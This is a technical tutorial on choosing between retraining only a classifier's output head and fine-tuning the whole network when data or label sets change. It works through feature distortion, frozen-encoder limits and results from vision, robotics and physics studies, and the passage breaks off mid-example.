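# Updating the Head or the Whole Network When Data and Labels Change

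## Encoders, output heads and the ways data change over time

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a product title, and assigns it a label from a fixed list. Most such networks have two parts. The encoder, which holds nearly all the weights, turns the input into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers called a feature vector. The head, usually a single layer, turns that vector into one score per label. Many recommender systems have the same structure, with catalogue items in place of labels. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on a large dataset (a pretrained encoder), attach a head for the labels they need, and continue training on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

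When the inputs or the list of labels change after training, the developer has to decide how much of the network to retrain. Retraining only the head takes little compute. Retraining the whole network takes more and also changes the vectors the head depends on. This decision depends largely on how well the encoder and head fit together, which researchers often call "alignment". This use of the word is unrelated to the goals of AI systems.

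### From feature vector to label

Write h(x) for the feature vector that the encoder produces from an input x, and suppose it has d entries. A linear head is a matrix W with one row of d numbers for each label. The score of label k is the dot product of its row with the feature vector:

s_k = w_k · h(x)

Many heads also add a constant for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and the network predicts the label with the highest probability. For example, if d = 2, the feature vector is (2, 1), and the rows are (1, 0) for "boots" and (0, 1) for "sandals", the scores are 2 and 1. Softmax gives about 73% and 27%, so the network labels the picture "boots".

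The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Each gradient step adds a multiple of h(x) to the correct label's row of W and subtracts a multiple of h(x) from every other row, in proportion to the probability wrongly given to that row's label. Over many steps, each row comes to point in the direction that the feature vectors of its class share. A row of the head is therefore called a class vector, and the rows together make up the output embedding space.

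Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, tested how well the rows of a classification head serve as class prototypes. They used five image encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection with 21,841 classes. They took the rows for the 1,000 classes of the smaller ImageNet-1K benchmark, discarded the constants and the length of each row, and assigned each image to the class whose row made the smallest angle with the image's feature vector. Using only the rows' directions lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 1 percentage point, for instance from 83.29% to 82.67% with the encoder ConvNeXt.

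Theory also gives a reason to expect this. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) starts from neural collapse, a regime in which the training error has reached zero, the feature vectors of each class cluster around their mean, and each row of the head lines up with the mean of its class. The theory assumes balanced classes and no more classes than feature dimensions. Large pretraining sets do not meet these conditions, so the accuracy test is the better evidence. The theory does explain why a developer can often skip training a row and instead store the mean feature vector of the class, called a class prototype.

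In the score formula, W has one row per label, so a change in the set of labels affects the head first. A new label has no row and therefore can't receive a score. Dropping a label means deleting its row. Merging two labels requires no training, because one can add their probabilities. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) does this with a matrix that records which fine label belongs to which coarse one. Splitting a label does require training, because the row for "shoes" produces a single score, which can't distinguish boots from sandals.

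The developer therefore has to create new rows, and often reinitialises the head by replacing the whole matrix with random or zero values. This discards only a small share of the network's weights. *A universal vision transformer for fast calorimeter simulations* (2026) describes a network that simulates particle showers in physics detectors. A new detector can change the output length and require a new final layer and some new input layers, but more than 99% of the trainable weights are in the shared backbone and carry over.

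### How much of the network to retrain

Head-only fine-tuning freezes the encoder and trains only the head on the new data. With a linear head, this is called linear probing. Head-only fine-tuning takes little compute, partly because a frozen encoder always gives the same vector for the same input. In the probes of *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), for example, every training input passes through the encoder once, and a new head then trains on the stored vectors.

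End-to-end fine-tuning trains the encoder and head together, starting from the pretrained encoder, whereas training from scratch starts the encoder from random weights. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024), in *Seq-to-Final*, note that updating every parameter gives the most flexibility but may overfit when there are few new examples.

Partial fine-tuning means updating some but not all of the layers, whether at the input end, in the middle or at the output. Head-only fine-tuning is the smallest common case. Some vision papers use the term more narrowly, for tuning the last few blocks of a transformer while the rest stays frozen. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (Huang, Jin et al., 2022) uses it this way, and its protocol reduces to linear probing when no blocks are tuned. It helps to check which sense a results table uses.

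### Two years of one product classifier

An online marketplace might use a classifier to assign each listing to a category based on its title and photograph. Raghavan and Tejedor, who work on such a classifier at Shopify, report that it makes tens of millions of predictions a day over more than 10,000 categories.

In the first year, the marketplace signs up a group of sellers who photograph their goods on beds and kitchen tables. The classifier learned from studio pictures on white backgrounds. A sneaker photographed on a duvet should still be labeled a sneaker, so only the inputs have changed. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. Backgrounds also differ between real retailers. Gross, Walter and colleagues (2025) collected 271,700 fashion products from 40 shopping platforms and found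 clean backgrounds in 97% of the images, but unclean ones in 84% of the images from one retailer, Fashion Nova (*Cross-Platform E-Commerce Product Categorization and Recategorization*).

Early in the second year, the category team decides to move smartwatches from "electronics" to "watches", an existing category. The same listing now has a different correct label. This is concept shift, a change in P(y | x), which some authors call concept drift. Ji and colleagues create an extreme case by reversing the numbering of the ten classes in an image dataset, which changes the labels without changing the images.

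A few months later the team splits "shoes" into sneakers, boots and open shoes. This is a label-space change, in which labels appear, disappear, split or merge, and the head no longer has the right number of rows. Gross and colleagues proposed this split because they started from Google's product taxonomy, which has only two levels of categories for shoes but five for clothing. Such revisions are routine. Shopify (2024) issues its category list in dated versions, and the October 2024 version added categories in clothing, home goods and sports. Outside commerce, Lin and colleagues describe Mapillary, a set of street photographs for training self-driving cars, which went from 66 classes in its 2017 version to 116 in its 2021 version. Some classes split ("sidewalk" became "sidewalk" and "driveway") and others merged ("child" and "police officer" went into "special subject").

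The distinction between the last two types is partly a matter of convention, since after a split the same picture also has a new correct label. In practice, they differ in how they affect the head. Concept shift leaves W with the right shape but the wrong values, whereas label-space change makes the shape itself wrong. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) list a further type, label shift, in which only the frequencies of the labels change, as when boots outsell sandals in December. They also note that the types usually occur together.

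### Testing on later data, and training on it

Two quite different experiments go by the name of studying temporal shift, and papers do not always make clear which one they ran.

In the first, researchers tune a model once and then test it on data from a later period. Holzinger and Colletti used 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, training models to predict the sitter's sex from all portraits up to a given year and testing them on every later period. Their best convolutional networks reached about 93% accuracy on the period they were trained through and lost nearly 14 points on later ones. Nine pretrained encoders, frozen and fitted with new linear heads, started with lower accuracy and lost 7.9 to 10.4 points. The convolutional networks were trained on the portraits from scratch, so the results do not cleanly compare head-only with end-to-end fine-tuning.

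In the second experiment, the developer has labelled examples from the new period and updates the model with them. *Seq-to-Final* uses this setup. In its main synthetic sequences, 16,000 images come from three earlier steps and 4,000 from the last, and accuracy is measured only on the last step. Training on all the history and then fine-tuning on the last step tended to do well on these sequences.

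Results from the first kind of experiment do not necessarily carry over to the second. In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different one. For a model tuned only on first-year listings, second-year listings are OOD, and changing the encoder can hurt performance on them. One known mechanism is feature distortion, in which fine-tuning shifts the features of familiar inputs more than those of other inputs. Once the developer fine-tunes on labelled second-year listings, those listings are ID, and the gradient moves the encoder toward fitting them. Performance on the first-year listings is then at risk from catastrophic forgetting. So a frozen encoder that holds up well over time may still be the wrong choice when fresh labels are available. A live system alternates between the two situations, because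 the model updated this month is then used on next month's unseen listings.

### Two forms of misalignment and the refit test

Head-encoder misalignment means that the head cannot get the information it needs from the encoder's vectors. This happens in two ways, which require opposite repairs.

A frozen encoder may not capture the distinctions that new labels require. The marketplace classifier's first-year training did not reward the encoder for separating boots from sandals, and if it maps both to nearly the same vectors, no new head can separate them. Lin and colleagues measured this problem with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. They trained a network to recognise 123 biological orders, then changed the labels to 810 species and supplied 50,000 newly labelled images. A new head on the frozen encoder reached 50.8% accuracy, averaged over classes, while end-to-end fine-tuning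 reached 73.6% and a network trained from scratch reached 65.7%. The frozen features limited the new head, since doubling the species-labelled data raised its accuracy only 3 points, to 54.1%, but raised the accuracy of end-to-end fine-tuning 11 points, to 84.5%.

Pretrained features can capture most, but not all, of what new data requires. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies how networks that stand in for numerical solvers of physical equations adapt to shapes absent from pretraining. Retraining only the head and the normalisation layers gave an error of 0.0566, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. Retraining the same layers in a network with no pretraining, with the rest frozen, gave an error of 0.5526.

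In the other form, the encoder changes, but the head or a stored vector still matches the old encoder. When an update changes the vector that an encoder produces for the same input, researchers call the change representational drift. A small amount can matter. In *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a study of detecting shadows in overhead images, one network paired the pretrained encoder DINOv3 with a decoder, which acts as the head. Joint training had moved the encoder's weights by only about 2% relative to their starting values. The experimenters reset the encoder to those starting values and retrained it with the decoder frozen, and the network performed worse than before any retraining. They attribute this to the decoder being calibrated to vectors that the new encoder no longer produced.

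Stored vectors go stale in the same way. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an encoder invalidated existing cluster labels, despite a penalty meant to keep the vectors stable. The remedy was to cluster the old data again. A recommender that compares new users' vectors with item vectors from last year's encoder has the same problem.

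The two forms can be told apart by freezing the current encoder, fitting a new linear head on labelled data for the task in question, and measuring how much of the lost accuracy returns. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) fits the best linear head on the original task's data before and after the update, and subtracts the second accuracy from the first. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this difference deep forgetting, and call the ordinary drop in the accuracy of the network's own output shallow forgetting. Suppose the marketplace's classifier falls from 90% to 70% on its old categories after an encoder update, while newly fitted heads score 91% before the update and 88% after it. Then 3 of the 20 lost points reflect worse features, and the other 17 come from an outdated head that can be refitted with little compute.

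In published tests, the refit often recovers a great deal. *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) notes that a new linear classifier on the final features can score far above the head trained with the encoder. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from the new encoder's vectors back to the old encoder's and checked which internal features reappeared. Many did, though fewer as the network learned more tasks.

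Refitting the head is uninformative by itself when the labels are new, because the head is already fresh and there is no earlier accuracy to compare with. The developer has to compare the refitted network with one whose encoder was free to change, as Lin and colleagues did. The refit also needs enough data. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that many different boundaries separate a small stored sample perfectly and still misclassify the wider population, so a poor refit may be due more to the sample than to the encoder.

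A linear head can use only information that is linearly readable from the encoder's features. Huang and colleagues found that the MoCo-v3 encoder beat theirs under linear probing, but theirs led by 3.8 points when they also trained a single transformer block. Failure after refitting the head is therefore good evidence that a linear head will not suffice, but weaker evidence that the features have lost the information.

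## What a new head can recover from a frozen encoder

Training only the head is an easy optimisation problem. With the encoder frozen, every training example is a fixed vector h(x), and each score w_k · h(x) is linear in the head's weights. The cross-entropy loss for an example with correct label y is

−s_y + log Σ_j exp(s_j)

The first term is linear in the weights and the second is convex, meaning it never curves downward, so the whole loss is convex in W. Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum, and gradient descent with a sensible step size approaches the lowest possible training loss from any starting values. That guarantee no longer holds when the encoder trains too, because the scores then depend on products and nonlinear functions of the encoder's weights.

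When a carefully fitted head performs poorly, the optimiser has not got stuck, so either there are too few labelled examples to determine the weights or the features do not contain what the task needs. Labelling more examples fixes only the first problem.

### A target that the features do not contain

Suppose every input consists of three independent numbers, x1, x2 and x3, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder keeps two of them, h(x) = (x1, x2), because the old task depended on those two. The new task is to predict

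y = 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x3

which has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A linear head predicts a·x1 + b·x2, and its mean squared error is

(0.6 − a)² + b² + 0.64

The best choice is a = 0.6 and b = 0, which leaves 0.64 of the variance unexplained. More labels or a nonlinear head would not reduce this, because x1 and x2 carry no information about x3.

Training the encoder as well removes the limit, because the encoder can replace x2 with x3. With h(x) = (x1, x3), a head with weights 0.6 and 0.8 predicts y exactly. The encoder is no larger than before, but anything that relied on x2 now fails. For linear networks, a theorem shows that end-to-end fine-tuning has a similar advantage on in-distribution data under suitable conditions.

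### How far more labels help

*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of a head on a frozen encoder for a simplified model, in the limit of many features and many examples. The encoder is a principal component analysis of unlabelled data, which keeps the m directions along which the inputs vary most. The head is a linear regression on n labelled examples. The target is a linear function of the inputs with weight vector w*, plus noise of variance σ².

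Their general formula has a term for signal that the fit misses, a term for signal that leaks in through correlated inputs, and a variance term. If the new task's inputs are independent with variance 1, and there are more labels than features, it simplifies to

expected squared error = (‖w*‖²·p⊥ + σ²) / (1 − m/n)

Here p⊥ is the share of w*'s squared length that lies in directions the encoder dropped. The numerator is the error floor. The denominator accounts for the error added by estimating m weights from n examples, and it approaches 1 as labels accumulate.

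In the three-variable example, ‖w*‖² = 1, p⊥ = 0.64, σ² = 0 and m = 2, so the error is 0.64 / (1 − 2/n). With 100 labels it is about 0.65, close to the floor of 0.64. Real encoders have far more features, so their error approaches its floor more slowly. For 512 features, the error is twice the floor at 1,024 labels, 11% above it at 5,120, and 1% above it at 51,200.

The signal the encoder drops, 0.8·x3, raises the lowest error a new head can reach. It also makes the head harder to fit, because it acts as random noise in the labels for a regression on x1 and x2. An encoder that drops more signal therefore needs more labels to get within a given distance of its own, higher error floor.

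By the same analysis, training error under these conditions is the floor multiplied by (1 − m/n), so it rises towards the floor as labels accumulate, while test error falls towards it. A wide gap between the two means that more labels should help. A narrow gap with poor accuracy suggests that the features are missing signal or the labels are noisy, since both raise the floor. Changing the encoder can reduce only the dropped signal, so a trial run of end-to-end fine-tuning can help distinguish these causes. If there are fewer labels than features, training error is zero however much signal the encoder dropped, so it cannot be used for this diagnosis.

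A new head can partly make up for an input missing from the encoder's output if that input is correlated with one that remains. Suppose x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.5 in the new training data. The best head then puts a weight of 0.4 on x2 as a substitute for the missing x3, which reduces the unexplained variance from 0.64 to 0.48. Njaradi and colleagues call this leaked signal. It improves predictions only while the correlation lasts. If x2 and x3 become independent in next month's data, the same head has an error of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for a head that ignores x2.

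The formula also implies that a frozen encoder can have too many features for a small labelled set, because dropping features raises p⊥ but lowers m/n. Njaradi and colleagues found that strong compression is best when pretraining data are plentiful and labels are scarce, and that little or no compression is best when labels are plentiful. They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining, by fitting linear heads for sentiment classification on the leading principal components. With 2,000 labelled examples, checkpoints with longer pretraining benefited more from compression. With larger sets, accuracy kept rising as they added components. At around 100 examples, the best number of components was high again, which they attribute to the sentiment signal lying mostly outside the dominant directions.

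The scale of each feature also affects what a new head learns. Multiplying one feature by ten doesn't change what a linear head can compute, because the head can divide the matching weight by ten. With limited labels, though, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin around the training examples, and that boundary depends on the scale of each feature. In *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*, Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023) froze an image encoder and trained a single linear layer on top with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of two altered versions of one image and pushes apart those of different images. How well linear classifiers performed on the layer's output depended on a setting of that loss. Gui and colleagues traced the difference to the layer stretching or shrinking the directions that separate the classes. Rescaling the features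 takes little compute, so it is worth trying before concluding that the encoder lacks something.

### Why training on old labels removes distinctions

In the example, the encoder dropped x3 because the old task did not need it. Neural collapse has a similar effect in real encoders. If the marketplace trains its classifier with a single "shoes" class, the vectors for boots and sandals both move towards the "shoes" mean. The differences between boots and sandals remain only in the spread around that mean, which shrinks as training continues.

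In *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) worked this out for a small two-layer network trained only on class labels. In each input, one coordinate gives the class (+1 or −1), another gives the subclass (+1 or −1), and the rest are noise. Each layer multiplies every coordinate by a separate weight, then zeroes any value smaller than a threshold.

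The loss splits into one term per coordinate, and the subclass term is lowest when the network outputs zero for that coordinate. So gradient descent lowers the subclass weights and raises the thresholds in both layers until the signal no longer gets past the second layer. The gradient shrinks with the signal, so the first layer stops changing while it still passes the subclass through. The first layer's output then keeps information about the subclass that the final output lacks. The proof needs assumptions about the starting weights. Strong weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, would remove this information from the first layer as well.

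Xue and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 fine labels grouped into 20 coarse ones. They trained one ResNet-18 on the coarse labels with ordinary supervised training and another with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images with the same label. They froze each network and fitted new linear heads for both label sets, using features from just before and just after the projection head, a small block of layers at the end of the network that developers often discard after training.

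| Training on coarse labels | New head's labels | Features before projection head | Features after projection head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20 coarse | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| Supervised | 100 fine | 33.7% | 29.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 20 coarse | 55.2% | 53.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 100 fine | 36.0% | 25.7% |

Features from earlier and later layers do about equally well on the 20 coarse labels. On the 100 fine labels, the later features score 4 points lower than the earlier ones under supervised training and over 10 points lower under the contrastive loss, because the later layers had specialised in the coarse labels. This gap is better evidence of specialisation than the drop in accuracy from coarse to fine labels, since accuracy would be lower on 100 labels than on 20 in any case.

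The collapse was only partial. Even the most collapsed features gave 25.7% accuracy on the fine labels, while a classifier that identified the coarse class 53% of the time and then guessed among its five fine classes would score about 11%. The networks were also weak on the coarse task, so these gaps may differ in size for stronger encoders.

A developer who has to split a label can therefore attach the new head to an earlier layer without training the encoder. In the theory of Xue and colleagues, the more the new task differs from the old one, the closer the best layer tends to be to the input. They consider it very hard to predict the best layer, so in practice the developer would fit heads on several layers and compare them.

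### Class vectors that come from outside

A freely trained linear head can adapt to any orientation of the encoder's vectors. If the encoder outputs R·h(x) instead of h(x), for any invertible matrix R, the head can use the rows w_k·R⁻¹ and produce the same scores. The information the head needs can therefore lie along any directions in the feature space.

Some systems use fixed class vectors from another source. An image classifier can use text embeddings that a language encoder produces from the label names, so a new label needs no training images. A recommender can score products using item embeddings that other services also rely on and that the team cannot change. The score of label k is then c_k · h(x) with c_k fixed, so the encoder must produce vectors that align with the fixed class vectors.

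If a head has fixed rows (1, 0) for boots and (0, 1) for sandals, and the encoder maps every boot to (0, 1) and every sandal to (1, 0), the head gets every example wrong. A trainable head could get them all right by swapping the rows. Refitting the head would show that the features separate the classes perfectly, but the original system can't use that separation because its rows are fixed.

One remedy is to train a matrix A between the encoder and the fixed rows, so that the score becomes c_k · A·h(x). This can undo the swap, but it is still more restrictive than a free head because all labels share the same A. If the text embeddings of "Chelsea boots" and "ankle boots" are nearly identical, A can hardly separate their scores, however well the image features distinguish them. With 10,000 labels and vectors of length 512 on both sides, a free head has about 5.1 million weights and A about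 260,000. A therefore needs fewer labeled examples, but its floor is at least as high as the free head's.

Robot control is a looser version of the same problem. The outputs are movements, and how similar two movements are depends on the arm and the objects, not on the network's design. The output vectors are not strictly fixed, because the layers that turn features into movements can be trained. But the encoder learned its features for a different kind of output, usually text.

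### Robot policies with a frozen vision encoder

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Robot developers turn such models into control policies by training them on recorded demonstrations to predict arm movements from a camera image and an instruction. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple version of this conversion to compare models. They add one trainable token to the model's input and pass the vector that the model computes for it through a small network that outputs the next few movements. The additions make up less than 1% of the weights.

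To measure the importance of each part, three models were trained twice, once with every weight trainable and once with the vision encoder frozen. The language model and the action layers were trained both times. In the SimplerEnv simulator, policies trained on real demonstrations from the BridgeData V2 dataset attempt four tasks, such as picking up a carrot or stacking cubes. In the Calvin simulator, the score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, in a scene absent from training.

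| Model | SimplerEnv success, all trained | SimplerEnv success, vision frozen | Calvin, all trained | Calvin, vision frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 48.0% | 24.0% | 3.86 | 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 25.5% | 4.06 | 2.82 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 55.3% | 13.3% | 3.51 | 0.50 |

Each SimplerEnv success rate comes from 24 trials in each of four scenes, so chance could change it by several points, but not by 21 to 42. In a control that froze the word embeddings instead, SimplerEnv success changed by at most 3 points.

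The drop could have come from the images, since the policies learned from real photographs but were tested on rendered scenes, and the encoder may have had to adapt to the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested this with another model, Qwen3-VL 4B. Before building the policy, they trained the model to predict the robot's actions, written as a sequence of tokens, from the real BridgeData images, with the vision encoder frozen in one version and trained in the other. They then built policies on the resulting models, keeping the vision encoder frozen. Success was 27.6% without the extra step, 28.0% with the step but a frozen encoder, and 45.7% when the encoder had trained on actions.

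The extra step used no simulated images, so its benefit came from what the encoder learned about actions. The frozen encoder recovered about 18 of the 29 points separating it from a fully trained policy, which reached 56.3%. This fits the idea that features learned for describing images leave out details needed to move an arm. Policies trained from scratch collapsed on both simulators, so pretraining still mattered a great deal.

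In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared two robot policies trained the same way, except that one had a frozen vision encoder. For each of 6,000 recorded episodes, they found the ten episodes with the most similar feature vectors and the ten with the most similar arm movements, and scored how well the two sets matched. Freezing the encoder lowered task success by 40% and the matching score by 41%, from 0.0245 to 0.0144. The original vision-language model scored 0.0188 before any robot training, so training the language model around a frozen encoder had made the features match the movements less well.

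That comparison involves one pair of policies, and Xie and colleagues stress that the link between their score and success is only a correlation. Across a separate set of 14 frozen vision encoders, the correlation was 0.68 when policies learned from very few demonstrations and 0.24 with the largest number. More demonstrations apparently let the trainable layers make up for weak features, as expected when the problem is partly a shortage of examples.

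Other robot studies disagree about whether freezing the vision encoder helps. In *OpenVLA* (2024), training the encoder gave significantly higher success than freezing it for both policies tested, although earlier work on vision-language models had found that freezing helped. In *MAPS* (2025), freezing the vision encoder generally improved performance, while freezing the language layers brought success on SimplerEnv close to zero. A difference in starting points might explain the conflict, since the experiment with action tokens shows that a frozen encoder does far better once it has learned from robot data. The benchmark may also matter, because some ways of freezing in *MAPS* helped on one benchmark and hurt on another.

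### Whether a larger head is enough

A nonlinear head can succeed where a linear head fails if the features contain the needed information in a form that a linear head cannot use. Suppose the encoder keeps only x1 and x2, and the new target is their product, x1·x2. The best linear head explains none of the variance, while a small nonlinear network can compute the product almost exactly. If the target is instead 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x3, a nonlinear head does no better than a linear one because the encoder does not keep x3.

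The robot results suggest that, in one setting, even a very large head does not make up for a frozen encoder. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable weights with its vision encoder frozen, but it succeeded in only 25.5% of trials. The fully trained 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in 48.0% with half as many trainable weights.

In *CLEAR*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test from particle physics. The BESIII experiment in Beijing records the particles produced when a short-lived particle called the J/ψ decays. The J/ψ can decay in many ways, called channels. Their encoder turns up to 20 detected particles into one vector for the whole event. They pretrained it on 2 million simulated decays to reconstruct one hidden particle at a time and to give similar vectors to events from the same channel. The task was then to sort new events into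 the 100 most common channels.

They fitted heads of increasing depth to the frozen encoder, and then trained more of the network. In one intermediate option, they updated the head and the layers that combine the particles into a single vector, about 10% of all weights. They also repeated part of the comparison with an encoder pretrained on 10 million events.

| What trains | Accuracy, 2 million pretraining events | Accuracy, 10 million |
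|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 68.45% | not given |
| Two-layer head | 69.06% | 69.29% |
| Three-layer head | 68.96% | not given |
| Two-layer head and combining layers | 69.85% | 72.49% |
| Two-layer head and whole encoder | 71.91% | 74.53% |

A second layer in the head added 0.6 points and a third added nothing. End-to-end training added 2.85 points over the best frozen result, and its benefit was larger for rare channels. On macro-averaged F1, which weights all channels equally, end-to-end training reached 57.1%, compared with 52.4% for the two-layer head and 51.2% for the three-layer head.

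Five times as much pretraining data raised the result by only 0.23 points with a frozen encoder, but by 2.62 points with end-to-end training. The gain was 2.64 points when only the head and the combining layers, a tenth of the weights, were trained. So the larger pretraining run had produced better information about the individual particles, but much of it was lost when the frozen layers condensed 20 particles into one vector, and no head that starts from that vector can recover it.

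A larger head helped more when pretraining had not used the channel labels. Chen and colleagues pretrained an encoder on only the hidden-particle task. On that encoder, a linear head reached 61.9% and a two-layer head 64.6%, a gain of 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 when pretraining used the channel labels. The encoder had evidently captured channel information that a linear head could not fully extract. End-to-end training still did better, at 68.1%.

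The main comparison favours the frozen encoder because it uses the same 100 channels the encoder was pretrained on. A new set of labels would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues did examine eight channels absent from pretraining, but only to see whether the frozen features marked their events as unusual. They measured how often a distance-based score rated an event from a new channel as more unusual than a familiar one, where chance is 50%. For new channels that ended in a combination of particles not seen in pretraining, the figure was between 77% and 89%. It was lower, between 64% and 77%, for channels that ended in familiar particles and differed only in an intermediate state, which the final particles do not reveal directly. A head trained on labelled examples might separate these events better than a distance score does.

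## What a reinitialised head does to the encoder when both are trained

Training the encoder together with the head removes the error floor of a frozen encoder, but it also lets an untrained head change the encoder. Under the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the feature vector of an example with correct label y is

Σ_k (p_k − [k = y]) · w_k

where [k = y] is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. A gradient step on the encoder's weights tends to move h(x) the opposite way, towards the class vector of the correct label and away from the rest, by amounts proportional to the errors in the probabilities.

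With a trained head, the class vectors already point towards the features of their classes and most probabilities are nearly right, so the encoder receives only small corrections. With a reinitialised head, the class vectors point in random directions and the probabilities are wrong for almost every example. Suppose the marketplace splits "shoes" into sneakers, boots and open shoes, and gives each a new random class vector. The encoder then starts moving the features of boots in a random direction, even if the pretrained features already separated boots from open shoes along another one. The head would soon have learned to use that existing direction, but by then the encoder has changed.

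### Which features move

The harm from changing the encoder depends on which inputs the change affects. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed this for a two-layer linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The encoder is a matrix B that maps d inputs to k features, h(x) = Bx, and the head is a vector v, so the prediction is v · Bx. The true outputs come from an ideal encoder B* and head v*, and the pretrained encoder B₀ differs from B* by at most ε after the best possible rotation.

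The training inputs form the rows of a matrix X and the correct outputs form a vector Y. These inputs span only some of the directions in which an input could vary. Kumar and colleagues consider sizes such as 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 directions. Many different networks therefore fit the training data perfectly, and the starting weights determine which one gradient descent reaches.

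For the squared-error loss, the gradient for the encoder is

2 · v · (XBᵀv − Y)ᵀ · X

The first factor is the current head and the middle factor holds the prediction errors, so a bad head makes the update large and arbitrary. The last factor, X, limits which input directions the update can affect. If no training example has a component along a direction u, then Xu = 0, and the encoder's output for u does not change from its pretrained value. The features of training inputs therefore change while those of inputs in unseen directions do not, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. The same head is applied to both, but it has adapted only to the features that changed.

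### A case with two inputs

Suppose the true output is x1 + x2, so the true weights are (1, 1). The encoder computes one feature, b1·x1 + b2·x2, and pretraining has set (b1, b2) to the right direction, (0.707, 0.707). The head is a single number v that starts at 0, and the network predicts v·b1·x1 + v·b2·x2. In the fine-tuning data, x2 is always zero.

Only b1 and v receive gradients, because b2 multiplies an input that is always zero. Each gradient is the prediction error times the other weight, so b1² and v² grow by the same amount, and b1² − v² keeps its starting value of 0.5. Training stops when v·b1 = 1, which fits the data perfectly. These two equations give v = 0.88 and b1 = 1.13. The weight on x2 is then 0.88 × 0.707 = 0.62 instead of 1.

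Stopping earlier would not help, because the weight on x2 is always 0.707·v, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.62 and is closest to 1 at the end.

Head-only fine-tuning leaves b1 at 0.707 and raises v to 1.41, which gives weights of exactly (1, 1). The pretrained feature had x1 and x2 in the right proportion, so learning the scale from x1 alone was enough. If the developer then unfreezes the encoder, the training error is zero, so both gradients are zero and the weights stay at (1, 1). Linear probing followed by end-to-end fine-tuning from the probed head is called LP-FT.

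A random start can do worse than a zero start. If v begins at −1, the quickest way to fit the data is to flip the sign of b1. Training ends at v = −1.13 and b1 = −0.88, again with no training error, but the weight on x2 is −0.80.

### The lower bound on out-of-distribution error

The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends this to any number of inputs and features. At every moment of end-to-end fine-tuning, the expected squared error L on out-of-distribution inputs satisfies

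√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

The number σ measures how much the out-of-distribution inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. If they do not vary in some direction, σ is zero and the bound is uninformative.

The angle θ compares the directions the pretrained encoder responds to with the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine is large when every feature depends substantially on missing directions. The cosine is zero when the training data fully cover one of the directions the encoder uses, which makes the bound vacuous.

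φ is the head's error before fine-tuning, defined by φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|, where v₀ is the initial head. It is large when the head starts at zero or at small random values. w* is the vector of true weights on the inputs, and its length ‖w*‖ only adjusts for scale.

The last term, ε, is the error in the pretrained features. It is subtracted, so the guarantee weakens as the encoder gets worse. Kumar and colleagues explain that fine-tuning could in principle cancel errors from pretraining. They consider this very unlikely, but their proof cannot rule it out.

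In the two-input example, cos θ is 0.707, φ is 2 and ε is 0. If the two inputs vary independently with variance 1 at test time, the bound is 0.24 and the actual value of √L is 0.38. The theorem requires the training data to lack one more direction. Adding a third input with a true weight of 0 meets this requirement and changes none of these numbers. The bound can also be far below the actual error. A head that starts at −1.41 has φ = 0, so the bound is zero, but training ends with a weight of −1 on x2.

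The proof generalises the constant b1² − v² to encoders with several features, where the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays fixed throughout training. The features never change in the unseen directions, so the head has to come close to v* to predict well there. If the head starts far from v*, it must move a long way, and because the matrix is fixed, the encoder must also change a lot. This makes predictions worse in the directions the encoder was trained on. Such a model therefore makes errors on some group of inputs whether or not its head gets close to v*.

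### When the pretrained features are slightly wrong

In the two-input example the pretrained feature was perfect, so freezing it added no error. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the encoder is imperfect, end-to-end fine-tuning has lower in-distribution error than head-only fine-tuning, provided that end-to-end fine-tuning converges to a minimum of its loss and the training data vary in more directions than the encoder has features. Head-only fine-tuning does worse because no head on the frozen features can fit the data exactly, which is also why head-only training has a ceiling.

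A three-input version shows both effects. The true weights are (1, 1, 1), the fine-tuning data vary only in x1 and x2, and the single pretrained feature points along (1, 0.8, 1), so it underweights x2. Each input has variance 1 when it varies.

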